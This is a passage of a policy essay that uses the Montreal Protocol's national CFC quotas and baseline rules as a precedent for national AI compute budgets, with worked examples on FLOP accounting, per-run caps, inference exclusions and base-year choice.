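# The Montreal Protocol's national quotas as a precedent for compute budgets

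## The ozone treaty and the idea of a national compute budget

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty that limits how much of certain industrial chemicals each member country may make and use per year. It binds 198 Parties (197 states and the European Union). A national compute budget would similarly limit how much computing power each country could use per year on a given class of artificial intelligence work. No such budget exists. The Protocol is the obvious model to consider because rich and poor countries alike accepted its national quotas on an industrial product and have operated under them for decades.

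### From refrigerants to national quotas

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which date from 1928, in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Frank Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, proposed that the molecules are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms that destroy ozone. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer and eye damage. The hypothesis was contested for ten years, and only a few countries, including Norway, acted on it. In 1985 three scientists of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements of abnormally low ozone near the South Pole. The hole was much larger than scientists had expected, and Jehn, in a short history of the treaty, credits the shock with getting the negotiations moving.

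Twenty countries had signed the Vienna Convention that same year. It set up ways to share data and cooperate but required no cuts, which is a large part of why they could agree on it. Agreeing on cuts was harder. Some governments wanted percentage reductions, others a single global ceiling, and others a ban on consumption that left production alone. The Protocol of 16 September 1987 settled on percentage reductions for each country. The original *Article 2*, which the United Nations Environment Programme publishes, limited each Party's yearly consumption of the main CFCs (roughly, production plus imports minus exports) to its 1986 level from July 1989, 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. It set similar limits on production.

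The Montreal Protocol's limits apply to each country's total for a year. The treaty sets no maximum size for a CFC plant or a batch of refrigerant. A government could choose to meet its limit by closing one factory or by cutting production at ten. Nearly all proposals for AI so far work differently.

### Counting compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works, and total FLOP measures how much work it has done.

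A training run turns a blank model into a useful one by adjusting its parameters, the (often billions of) numbers that determine its behaviour. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, including later fine-tuning of a finished model. Its draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than people.

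Hardware is usually measured against Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, or nearly 10^15. One chip running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a year performs about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, called a chip-year. A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 32 chip-years, or twelve days on a thousand chips that never idle. Real clusters idle a lot, so about twice that time is more realistic.

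Regulators turn to compute because they care about what a model will be able to do, and nobody can reliably predict that before training it. But more training compute tends to produce more capable models, and compute is a physical resource with few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists them: TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. CFC production was similarly concentrated in a few countries and companies, which is one reason people keep making the comparison.

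The usual legal device is a per-run threshold, which sets a limit or duty for any single training run above a given number of FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP. Drafts of international agreements mostly set lower thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed them and found proposals from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. One chip can reach 10^21 FLOP in twelve days, while a thousand chips need about four months to reach 10^25.

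### Why limit a total instead

The trouble with a limit on each run is that a developer has a good deal of say over what counts as a run.

The crudest way to evade a compute limit is to spread the work over several places, which is called "structured training" after the similar practice in finance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a project that needs 100,000 H100s and uses twenty data centres with 5,000 each. This wastes some compute, since the sites have to keep exchanging results over slower links. But even if it cost 30% more than a run in one place, a state bent on cheating could easily afford it. Splitting the work defeats a rule about the size of a data centre. A rule about the size of a run could still hold if inspectors can tell that the twenty sites are working on one model, but that is a lot to assume. *Toward a Global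 Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes FLOP caps built into chips, but acknowledges that users might still get round them by splitting tasks.

A developer can also split a run in time. The MIRI draft sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for training a new model and 10^23 FLOP for each later round of training on it, but its definitions do not add the rounds together. A developer could train a model to just under the first ceiling, then do ten further rounds just under the second, using almost 2 × 10^24 FLOP in total without any run breaking a limit. A separate rule requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP, so they could refuse further rounds partway through. The protection therefore depends mostly on the inspectors' discretion, not on the ceilings.

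A per-run ceiling also doesn't limit the number of runs. A country with 100,000 reference chips, busy half the time, uses 50,000 chip-years of compute annually, or about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. That is enough for about 1,600 runs of 10^24 FLOP each, and a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per run would allow all of them.

If the only danger is a single enormous model, a per-run limit is aimed at the right thing, because sixteen hundred modest models do not add up to one enormous model. But many of those smaller runs would be experiments, which is how developers learn to get the same capability from fewer FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that the FLOP needed has historically fallen threefold each year, so after two years a fixed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would permit what once took 9 × 10^24. They propose restricting the research directly, by allowing runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques on an approved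 list and by putting whole areas of AI research off limits. A yearly cap on each country's total compute would be a blunter way to address the same problem. It would make experiments scarce and leave each country to decide which ones were worth the compute.

A national total doesn't limit the size of any single run, though. A budget big enough for 1,600 runs of 10^24 FLOP also allows one run of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, and a government that feared falling behind would be tempted to use it that way. A tonne of CFCs did the same damage to the ozone layer whether it came from one factory or twenty, but concentrating compute in one run is itself part of the risk. A national training budget would therefore need to keep a per-run threshold as well.

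### What the existing drafts limit

The MIRI draft, published in November 2025, has the most detailed limits. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. These limits are deliberately tight. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Existing models could stay in use, since many are freely downloadable and could not be recalled.

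A second rule requires any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at half utilisation, working in 8-bit arithmetic, would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an undeclared cluster below the limit is poorly suited to training a forbidden model. The draft also forbids owners to rotate or network small stockpiles to get round the rule.

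None of this gives any country a quantity of its own. The ceiling on a run is the same for Belgium as for the United States, and the article on declared facilities sets no maximum for how many chips they may hold. Among the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for their ceiling is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That is a good guide to what sort of rule this is. It capped the size of each explosion and left the number of explosions open. (They also cite the START treaty of 1991, which did cap national totals, at 6,000 deployed warheads a side.)

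*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which Scholefield and colleagues also credit to Akash Wasil, is the forerunner of such drafts. Despite the word "global" in the title, the cap applies to each AI system separately. States would ban systems above 10^24 FLOP, regulate those above 10^21, and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban's threshold, which was expected to fall as algorithms improved. The ban is much stricter than the MIRI draft in one respect, because it also covers possessing and using such systems, civilian or military. The 50 to 100 models that MIRI would leave running would therefore be banned. The two drafts also count FLOP differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, while the MIRI draft converts to 16-bit operations or takes the raw count, whichever is higher.

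The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, goes furthest towards closing the loophole of chained runs. He would cap the compute behind any output of a model at 10^27 FLOP, about 32,000 chip-years, and the speed at which a model runs at 10^20 FLOP per second, the speed of 100,000 reference chips. The first cap covers everything that fed into the output: the original training, the preparation of data, later fine-tuning, and the training of any larger model that supplied examples to a smaller one. Ten rounds of extra training would therefore all count, but only towards the total for that one model. If a developer trains several candidates and a person picks the best, his rules do not count the discarded ones, which might account for most of the compute in a year of heavy experimenting.

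Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the MIRI draft and the plan with caps built into chips, do limit a total, by capping the production of AI chips. Production caps limit the total amount of computation that can be done later, so they resemble the CFC limits more closely than any per-run threshold does.

A search up to early October 2026 found no proposal that would give each country a yearly quota of FLOP. The nearest thing is Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2026 and describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". As *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes it, countries agree to cap their total production of robots and compute, and each sells tradable permits to the highest bidder. Like the ozone treaty, Plan A sets a national ceiling that the government divides among companies.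 But it allows the ceiling to grow by up to four times a year, whereas the Protocol required cuts, and it counts chips regardless of how they are used. The American cap for 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, which running at full capacity for a year would deliver roughly 1.6 × 10^32 FLOP, or 160 million runs at the MIRI ceiling. A cap that high might slow an industrial boom but would hardly limit training. Semafor, in a broadly sympathetic column in July, wrote that the politics "reads a bit like a fairy tale".

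*AI Cap-and-Trade (2026)* proposes yearly, tradable FLOP allowances, which are the right unit for a national compute budget, but it assigns them to companies instead of countries. The allowances cover only the running of models for consumers. The paper leaves out development because a blanket cap would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". People who want a budget because of what development might produce will see that effect on research as a reason to include it.

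### Where governments stand

Governments have done much less than the drafts propose. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) placed international compute proposals at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage". The main development since then came in September, when the United States and China agreed on talks and a channel for AI incidents after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The next exchange was due by November, according to Axios's report that month, "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". Earlier in September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" for companies to coordinate on the speed of development and for governments to cooperate globally, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed managing. Neither the dialogue, as announced, nor the essay's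 three steps set a figure for any country's compute.

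## Deciding what the quota counts

Limiting countries to 80% of a baseline requires a rule for calculating the baseline. In the Montreal Protocol, Article 1 defines production and consumption, and Article 3 gives the formula for converting tonnes of different chemicals into one number for each country. A compute budget would need its own definitions and formula.

### Production, consumption and the weighted total

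The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), with its amendments up to 2018, defines production as the amount of a controlled substance that a country makes, minus the amount it destroys using a technology the Parties have approved and the amount its factories use up entirely as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals). Recycled material does not count. Cleaning the refrigerant from a scrapped fridge and putting it into another fridge, for example, adds nothing to the world's supply.

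Consumption is net production plus imports minus exports. The term is a bit misleading, because the amount doesn't depend on when anyone uses the chemical. If a wholesaler imports a tonne and stores it for three years, the whole tonne counts as consumption in the year it arrived.

The deductions are based on what reaches the air. Destroyed CFCs never do, and feedstock mostly doesn't either, apart from leaks, because the chemical is "completely transformed", according to UNEP's *Data reporting instructions and guidelines*. Recycled refrigerant might well escape, but some country already counted it when it was new. Under the same guidelines, countries leave out chemicals inside finished goods to avoid counting them twice. The country that fills refrigerators with CFCs therefore counts those tonnes, and countries that import the refrigerators don't report them.

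The Protocol's original wording, reproduced in the Official Journal of the European Communities' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), deducted only destroyed amounts. Read literally, it counted CFC-113 made purely as an ingredient for another product (a feedstock) against a country's quota. The Parties added the feedstock and recycling exclusions in London in 1990, and the *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991) put the new definition into European law. Countries can use the feedstock exclusion without permission, but the Meeting of the Parties has to grant exemptions for essential uses.

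Article 3 then deals with the fact that a tonne of one chemical does more damage than a tonne of another. Each country multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by that chemical's ozone-depleting potential and adds up the results within each group. The sum is its calculated level:

calculated level = (tonnes of chemical 1 × its ozone-depleting potential) + (tonnes of chemical 2 × its ozone-depleting potential) + …

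CFC-11 has an ozone-depleting potential of 1.0 by definition, and CFC-113 has 0.8. Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 600 tonnes of CFC-113 in its base year, and uses 100 tonnes of the CFC-113 as feedstock. Only 500 tonnes of CFC-113 count, so the country's calculated level of production is 1,000 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.8 = 1,400 tonnes. If it also imports 200 tonnes of CFC-113 and exports 300 tonnes of CFC-11, its calculated level of consumption is 1,400 + 200 × 0.8 − 300 × 1.0 = 1,260 tonnes.

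When the limit on production falls to 80%, the country has to cut its total from 1,400 to 1,120. It can make 280 fewer tonnes of CFC-11, 350 fewer tonnes of CFC-113, or a combination of the two, without needing approval from anyone outside the country.

This freedom applies only within a group. The main CFCs are in one group and the halons, which are used in fire extinguishers and have ozone-depletion potentials of 3 to 10, are in another, so a country cannot make extra halons by cutting CFCs. In April 1987 the United States had proposed weighting all of these chemicals together, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987). The scientists at that session mainly wanted the CFCs grouped together. CFC-11 and CFC-12 accounted for about 70% of the predicted ozone loss, but if only those two had been controlled, factories could have switched to CFC-114 or CFC-115, which also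 last a very long time and have potentials of 1.0 and 0.6. Counting all the CFCs against one weighted limit leaves little or no reason to switch.

The weights depend on which harm the treaty is meant to prevent. CFC-11 and CFC-12 have the same weight for ozone, but CFC-12 warms the climate more than twice as much per tonne. When the Parties limited HFCs, which hardly affect ozone but warm the climate, they used warming potentials as the weights and kept the rest of the formula.

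### Why the treaty has two limits

Factories release less than 2% of the CFCs and halons they make. The rest escapes during use, testing and disposal. McDonald (1989) told the US Department of Energy in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* that the users are "extremely difficult to monitor and control". This is why governments chose to regulate further upstream, but it does not explain why they needed both a production limit and a consumption limit.

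The European Community wanted to limit only production. Its discussion paper *Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1986) argued that CFCs cannot be emitted if they are never produced, and that a quota on use would rely on detailed trade data which did not exist. In April 1987 its representative added that a shrinking supply would raise prices and so push every user towards substitutes, and that CFCs had the same effect on the stratosphere wherever they came from. All of this is true, and a production limit would probably have been enough to protect ozone if every producing country had joined.

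Limiting consumption as well as production protects countries that have no factories. Suppose one country makes 100 tonnes, uses 60 and sells 40 to a neighbour that makes none. If a treaty halves only production, the producing country can keep all 50 remaining tonnes, which cuts its own use by only a sixth and leaves the neighbour with nothing. If the treaty also halves consumption, the producing country can use only 30 tonnes at home and can sell the other 20 only as exports.

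A consumption limit alone would have the opposite weakness. Any country could expand its factories and take over another's export customers, so the production limit protects existing producers from one another. (It also guards against exports that disappear from the accounts. If a country sells CFCs to a state outside the treaty, the sale lowers its own consumption and raises nobody else's. Since 1993 exporters have not been allowed to subtract such sales.)

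In the spring of 1987 the Community proposed a compromise that would control production plus imports, without subtracting exports. On the figures above, the producing country would count 100 tonnes and its neighbour 40, for a total of 140 tonnes when only 100 exist. Every traded tonne would count twice, which would disadvantage countries that depend on trade. Subtracting exports removes the double counting, so world consumption equals world production as long as every country is in the treaty.

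Most countries make no advanced chips, so under a compute budget they would depend on imports. A treaty that limited only chip production would let the chipmaking countries, or the highest bidders, decide who got chips.

### Chips made, chips installed or chip-years

A compute budget could count three obvious things: the chips a country makes or acquires in a year, the chips it has installed, or the chip-years it spends on training. An invented example, also used in later sections, helps to compare them. The figures cover training and related experiments, and the last column shows how many runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP a country could do in a year if it did nothing else. Each run takes about 16,000 chip-years.

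| Country | People | Chip-years used per year | Chip-years per 1,000 people | Possible runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 million | 6,000,000 | 20 | 375 |
| B | 1,000 million | 2,000,000 | 2 | 125 |
| C | 100 million | 50,000 | 0.5 | 3 |

Counting new chips looks most like the treaty's method. A country's yearly additions would be the chips it makes plus imports minus exports. The negotiators knew that factories made more CFCs each year than users released, since the chemicals can take years to leak out of a refrigerator. But each tonne can do its damage only once, whereas a chip can be used every year until it breaks or its owner replaces it.

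Suppose A's training chips are busy half the time and last five years. A then has 12 million of them and has to buy 2.4 million a year to replace the old ones. If a treaty banned new chips entirely, A would still have 9.6 million after one year, enough for 300 of the large runs in the table. After four years it would have 2.4 million, enough for 75. A treaty that halved purchases would reduce A's stock by only 10% in the first year. So a limit on new chips could work well to slow growth over a decade, but it would only slowly reduce what a country can do now.

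The Protocol's deduction for destroyed chemicals also fails if a quota counts chips. A country that destroys a tonne of CFC can make another tonne without further harm to the ozone layer, but a country that scraps an old chip and gets permission for a new one probably gains computing power, because the new chip is faster. Weighting each chip by its speed, as Article 3 weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, would fix this.

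A limit on installed chips deals with the stock directly, and inspectors can count chips in a building. Before the Protocol, the European Community tried something similar by freezing the capacity of its factories to make CFC-11 and CFC-12. But a capacity limit has an effect only when the factories are running full, and A's chips are busy only 50% of the time. If A raises that to 75%, it gets 9 million chip-years instead of 6 million without buying anything.

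This leaves chip-years spent on training. They are a yearly flow, like tonnes produced, and they measure what a developer actually does. They can also be weighted by chip speed, as the Protocol weights chemicals by ozone damage. A chip at half the reference speed, running all year, counts as half a chip-year, and a government can meet its quota with any mix of chips. But a chip-year produces more capability each year as algorithms improve, whereas the damage done by CFC-113 stays at 0.8 times that of CFC-11.

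Chip-years are also the hardest of the three to count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that cloud providers already record chip-hours and chip types for billing, so part of the data exists. Nvidia's H100 has counters that track FLOP, but they were built for debugging and are open to anyone with access to the firmware. No working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter exists. One estimate is that developing the meter would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it.

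I think the best choice for a budget is still chip-years on training, with installed chips as a check on the reports. A country with 12 million chips cannot have used 15 million chip-years, and one that says it used 2 million should be able to explain what the other chips were doing.

### Compute from abroad

A developer in C can rent chips in a data centre in A and train a model there, with only data crossing the border. The treaty's formula works fairly well here. If the developer rents 20,000 chip-years, A's production stays at 6,000,000 and its consumption falls to 5,980,000, because it has exported 20,000. C's production stays at 50,000 and its consumption rises to 70,000.

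If the budget limited only computation within a country's borders, C would get an additional large run that counted against A's quota. If the data centre were in a country outside the treaty, the run would count against no quota. A limit on consumption would cover both cases, so for compute it would do more than share out supply. UNEP's rule for re-exports would cover companies that rent chips and sublet them. The rental would count as an import and the sublet as an export, so the two would cancel out in the accounts of the middleman's country.

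The Community's old complaint about trade data applies more strongly to compute. A customs officer can weigh a cylinder of refrigerant at a port, but rented compute shows up only in providers' records, and each provider's records cover only its own business. A customer can split its work among several providers in several countries. If a company based in country A rents chips through a subsidiary in country C, the treaty would also have to say which country consumed the compute, an issue that did not arise with CFCs.

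Finished models are easier to assign to a quota. Like the CFCs inside a refrigerator, the compute behind a model would count once, in the country where the developer used it, and a country that downloads the model would report nothing. But anyone can copy a model, unlike a refrigerator, so C could run the best model that A releases without using any of its own quota.

### Leaving out inference

Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Leaving it out of a compute budget would spare hospitals, schools and ordinary businesses, much as the feedstock exclusion spares chemical plants whose CFCs never reach the air.

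Chips used for inference only weakly resemble feedstock, because a factory uses up its feedstock, while the same chips can run inference in the afternoon and train a model at night. If A reclassified just 1% of its training as inference, it would free 60,000 chip-years, more than C's entire use and enough for three large runs.

Software can tell the two kinds of work apart to some extent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers using power draw, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested them against developers who disguise their work. Even if they were as accurate against those developers, and the 5% of errors translated directly into missed compute, A could hide 300,000 chip-years, or 18 large runs.

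Honest developers would have trouble too, since a good deal of training consists of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to make many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. If the attempts take up three quarters of a 16,000 chip-year run and the developer leaves them out, the run counts as 4,000, and C's 50,000 chip-years cover twelve runs instead of three (assuming C has the spare chips). The definition of training would have to include all computation that feeds into a model, as Aguirre's cap does.

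Some inference may also be dangerous in itself. A company that runs thousands of copies of a model as researchers to design the next one is doing work that many supporters of a budget want to slow down.

A compute budget could limit the damage by borrowing from UNEP's reporting rules, under which countries report their total production without deductions, list feedstock separately, and leave the subtraction to the treaty's secretariat. Each country would report all its chip-years and claim a deduction for inference, and anything it could not show to be inference would count as training. This would put the burden of proof on the party that holds the records, though the records themselves could still be unreliable.

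### One large run

All these problems have partial fixes. The difference in how the harm arises does not, at least not within a system of quotas.

The scientists advising the 1987 talks concluded that ozone responds to the total amounts of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, so a small country's CFCs did only a small amount of harm. If C had made 0.6% of the world's CFCs, the same as its share of compute in the example, the other countries could have left it out of the treaty with little effect on the ozone layer.

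With compute, leaving C out means leaving out enough for three runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year, each of which would take nearly all of C's chips for four months. If the fear is that a single run of that size could produce a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, or that its developers cannot control, C's 0.6% matters about as much as A's 75%.

Percentage cuts do little about this. If every country's quota were halved, A could still do 187 such runs, B 62 and C one. A 68% cut would stop C, but A could still do 120. Stopping A would take a cut of more than 99.7%, which would end the AI industry.

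Whether the cuts reduce the danger depends on how it arises. Suppose each large run carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. If the three countries did all 503 runs in the table, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 40%. Halving the quotas would lower it to about 22%, so the total number of runs matters a great deal in this case. If instead any competent developer who reaches 5 × 10^26 FLOP gets the dangerous model, the first run does the harm and the other 502 hardly change anything. Nobody knows how much of the real danger is of each kind.

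For the same reason, compute accounts have to be more accurate than CFC accounts. If A had under-reported its CFCs by 0.3%, the effect on the ozone layer would have been too small to measure. In the example, 0.3% of A's compute is 18,000 chip-years, enough to hide one complete run.

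## Choosing the base year

The Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs are percentages of each country's 1986 level, so the countries that used the most that year got the largest quotas. The choice of year also determined how strict the first limit was, because a freeze at the 1986 level meant a cut for any country whose use had grown since then.

### Why 1986

The main parties agreed on the year early. According to UNEP's record of the Geneva talks of April 1987, Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, the United States and the European Community all proposed a freeze at 1986 levels. They disagreed about most of what should follow the freeze. Tolba wanted production to fall to zero by 2000, while the Community offered one automatic cut of 20%. By 1 May, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported agreement in principle on a freeze in 1990 at 1986 levels. At that point 1986 was the latest complete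 year, so companies could no longer increase their CFC production for it.

The Soviet Union had suggested a different method the previous December. Under UNEP's *USSR Proposal for Article II* (1986), countries would agree on a yearly limit for world production of CFC-11 and CFC-12, then divide it into national consumption limits by population, with developing countries exempt. Unlike a base year, this formula would not have given larger quotas to countries that had used more in the past. Argentina's delegate complained in April that industrialized countries used several times as much per person as developing ones and had caused more than 80% of the pollution. The Christian Science Monitor's *China, Soviet Union, Japan Drag Feet on Curbs* (1989) reported that a senior Chinese official also wanted a "more equitable formula" for the third world. The treaty kept the base-year method but gave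 developing countries later base years (1995 to 1997 for CFCs).

Countries also get no credit for cuts they made before the base year. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, which lowered its 1986 level. In the European Community, sprays still accounted for 53% of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 used in 1986. McDonald noted that the Community could meet the 50% cut fairly easily just by giving up sprays, while American companies had to find substitutes in uses where CFCs were harder to replace, such as refrigeration.

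Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the treaty's control measures for the United States, describes a similar effect in the later climate talks. In an oral history published by ADST, an American association that interviews former diplomats, he says Europe got a "windfall" from emission cuts it had made for other reasons, such as Britain's move away from coal. Under a compute budget, a country whose companies paused large training runs for safety reasons during the base year would get a smaller quota. A compute treaty could let that country use the year before the pause instead, but other countries would then look for pauses of their own to claim.

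### Plants under construction

The 1987 text made one exception to the 1986 record. Under Article 2(6), a country that was not a developing country could add the output of unfinished CFC plants to its 1986 production. The plants had to meet several conditions, which UNEP's copy of the original text sets out:

- The plant was under construction or contracted for before 16 September 1987, the day the treaty was adopted.
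- National legislation had provided for it before 1 January 1987.
- The country finished it by 31 December 1990.
- Its output did not raise the country's consumption above 0.5 kg per person per year.

The clause names no country, but the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* listed it among the treaty's loopholes and said it would let the Soviet Union complete its plants. The wording fits the Soviet Union, where factories were built under five-year plans that had the force of law. Few Western chemical companies would have had a plant written into legislation. The Soviet plan then in progress ended on 31 December 1990.

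The ceiling of 0.5 kg per person limited use of the clause. The Soviet Union had about 280 million people, so it could use the clause only if it consumed no more than about 140,000 tonnes a year. The European Community, with about 320 million people, used 259,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 alone in 1986, or 0.8 kg per person.

It is unclear how much production the Soviet Union added. Countries had to notify the treaty's secretariat of any addition, but the secretariat kept national production figures confidential, and the Soviet figures in McDonald's 1989 report dated from 1975. Outsiders therefore could not check the size of the exception that other governments had accepted.

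### Baselines for the substitutes

A simple base year doesn't work for a chemical that companies have only just begun to use. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) damage the ozone layer much less than CFCs do, and the Parties wanted companies to switch to them temporarily. A quota based only on past HCFC use would have prevented that. So the baseline for industrialized countries is their 1989 HCFC consumption plus 2.8% of their 1989 CFC consumption, both weighted by ozone-depleting potential. The extra share was originally 3.1%, and *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered it in 1995.

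The 2.8% was weighted by ozone-depleting potential, so it allowed a larger tonnage of HCFCs than the percentage suggests. HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, has an ozone-depleting potential of 0.055, compared with 1.0 for CFC-12. For every 100 tonnes of CFC-12 that a country used in 1989, it could therefore use an extra 2.8 ÷ 0.055 = 51 tonnes of HCFC-22.

The Parties used the same method in 2016 when they agreed in Kigali to limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced HCFCs. The *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024) sets the baseline for most industrialized countries at average HFC consumption in 2011–2013 plus 15% of the HCFC baseline, all weighted by warming potential. Russia and four other former Soviet states add 25% instead. For developing countries, UNEP's *Article 5* adds 65% of the HCFC baseline to average HFC consumption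 in 2020–2022 or, for a second group, 2024–2026.

Suppose a developing country's HCFC baseline is 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, and it used an average of 5,000 tonnes of HFC-134a in its base years. The warming potentials are 1,810 and 1,430, so:

baseline = 5,000 × 1,430 + 0.65 × 10,000 × 1,810 = 18.9 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent

That would cover 13,200 tonnes of HFC-134a, more than two and a half times what the country was using. An add-on of 15% would cover only 6,900 tonnes.

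### Inflating the baseline

A future base year gives countries a reason to use more of a substance in that year. In 1995, the Parties set 2015 as the base year for developing countries' HCFCs. Those countries could have continued at their 2015 level from 2016 until a ban in 2040, so each extra tonne used in 2015 would have added a total of 24 tonnes to their later quotas.

In 2007 the Parties replaced this rule with a baseline equal to the average of 2009 and 2010, and moved the cuts earlier. An extra tonne in either year adds half a tonne to the baseline and, allowing for the later cuts, about 5.8 tonnes of quota in total between 2013 and 2039. The incentive to inflate the baseline is therefore much weaker, but still strong. For HFCs, an extra tonne in any year from 2020 to 2022 adds about 5.5 tonnes of quota up to 2044, and a small amount each year after that.

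Stored chemicals count in the year they arrive, so a baseline is cheap to inflate. An importer can buy extra in a base year and sell it later. The country gets a bigger quota, and the importer's only extra costs are storage and having money tied up in stock.

It is hard to establish how many countries raised their use in the base years to get larger quotas. In 2009 and 2010, the base years for HCFCs, developing countries were finishing their phase-out of CFCs and switching users to HCFCs, so HCFC use would probably have risen anyway. The pandemic disrupted trade and construction in 2020–2022, the HFC base years for most developing countries. Better evidence than rising use would be a jump in imports during the base years followed by a fall as soon as they ended, before the limits required one. The HFC base years for the second group of developing countries, which includes India and Saudi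 Arabia, end on 31 December 2026, so researchers will soon be able to look for this pattern there.

The part of an HFC baseline that comes from HCFCs is much harder to inflate because it is based on data from 2009 and 2010, and the Parties didn't agree on the formula until 2016. In the worked example, this part makes up 62% of the baseline.

Compute can't be stored, so a country would have to run its chips to inflate its baseline. But country A in the invented example has 12 million chips idle half the time. If a chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kW and electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, an extra chip-year costs about $860. For about $2.6 billion, A could raise its use in the base year from 6 million to 9 million chip-years and gain enough quota for another 187 runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP every year. Companies could use the extra compute for experiments or larger models, so a treaty that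 announced its base year in advance would probably speed up the training it was meant to limit.

### Correcting the record

Baselines come from data that countries report, and some of those data are wrong. UNEP's *Appendix II*, a guide to the treaty's reporting rules, describes how a country can request a correction. The country sends its request and supporting documents to the Implementation Committee, which deals with compliance. The committee examines the case with the treaty's secretariat and the body that runs the treaty's fund for developing countries, and the Meeting of the Parties has to approve the change.

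The procedure for revising base-year figures is slow for good reason, since a country that has exceeded its limit can return to compliance either by cutting its use or by finding that it used more in the base year than it had thought. The second is much easier, and it also raises every later quota.

Under a compute budget, raising A's base-year figure by 1% would add nearly four large runs to its quota every year. Records of past compute use might also be poor, since a company that trains models on its own chips has no cloud bills and may not have kept detailed logs from several years ago. Negotiators could ask countries to deposit their records before the formula is settled, when nobody yet knows which errors would benefit them. They could also set a date after which no country could raise its baseline.

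### When use grows 2.5 times a year

Using a past year solves the problem of inflated baselines, and with CFCs it cost little. Companies reporting to an American trade association made less than 600,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1982 and 806,000 in 1987, according to McDonald, which is growth of at least 6% a year. They made 7.7% more in 1987 than in 1986, so a freeze at the 1986 level would have cut 1987 output by about 7%. (The average hides large differences. Output grew by only 1.1% in the European Community and 1.7% in the United States, but by 36% elsewhere.)

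Suppose instead that a country's use of training compute grows 2.5-fold each year. The table compares how much a freeze would cut on its first day at the two growth rates. The last row uses the Protocol's gap of about three and a half years, from mid-1986 to the middle of the first control period.

| Age of the base year | Cut at 6% growth a year | Cut at 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6% | 60% |
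| 2 years | 11% | 84% |
| 3.5 years | 18% | 96% |

At 2.5 times a year, compute grows by about 8% a month, more than CFC output grew in a typical year. A six-month delay in ratification would make the freeze much harsher, though no one had voted for that. Slower growth would help, but even at 1.5 times a year, a base year two years old would mean a cut of 56%.

Some supporters of a compute budget would welcome an 84% cut, which would leave A with 60 large runs a year and C without enough compute for one. But a government that thinks it is agreeing to a freeze will discover the size of the cut when its companies start to complain. Negotiators who want a cut that large should argue for it openly.

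### Four ways to set a compute baseline

The next table applies the main options to the invented example, assuming that use in all three countries grows 2.5-fold each year. Figures are in chip-years per year.

| Baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use two years ago | 960,000 | 320,000 | 8,000 |
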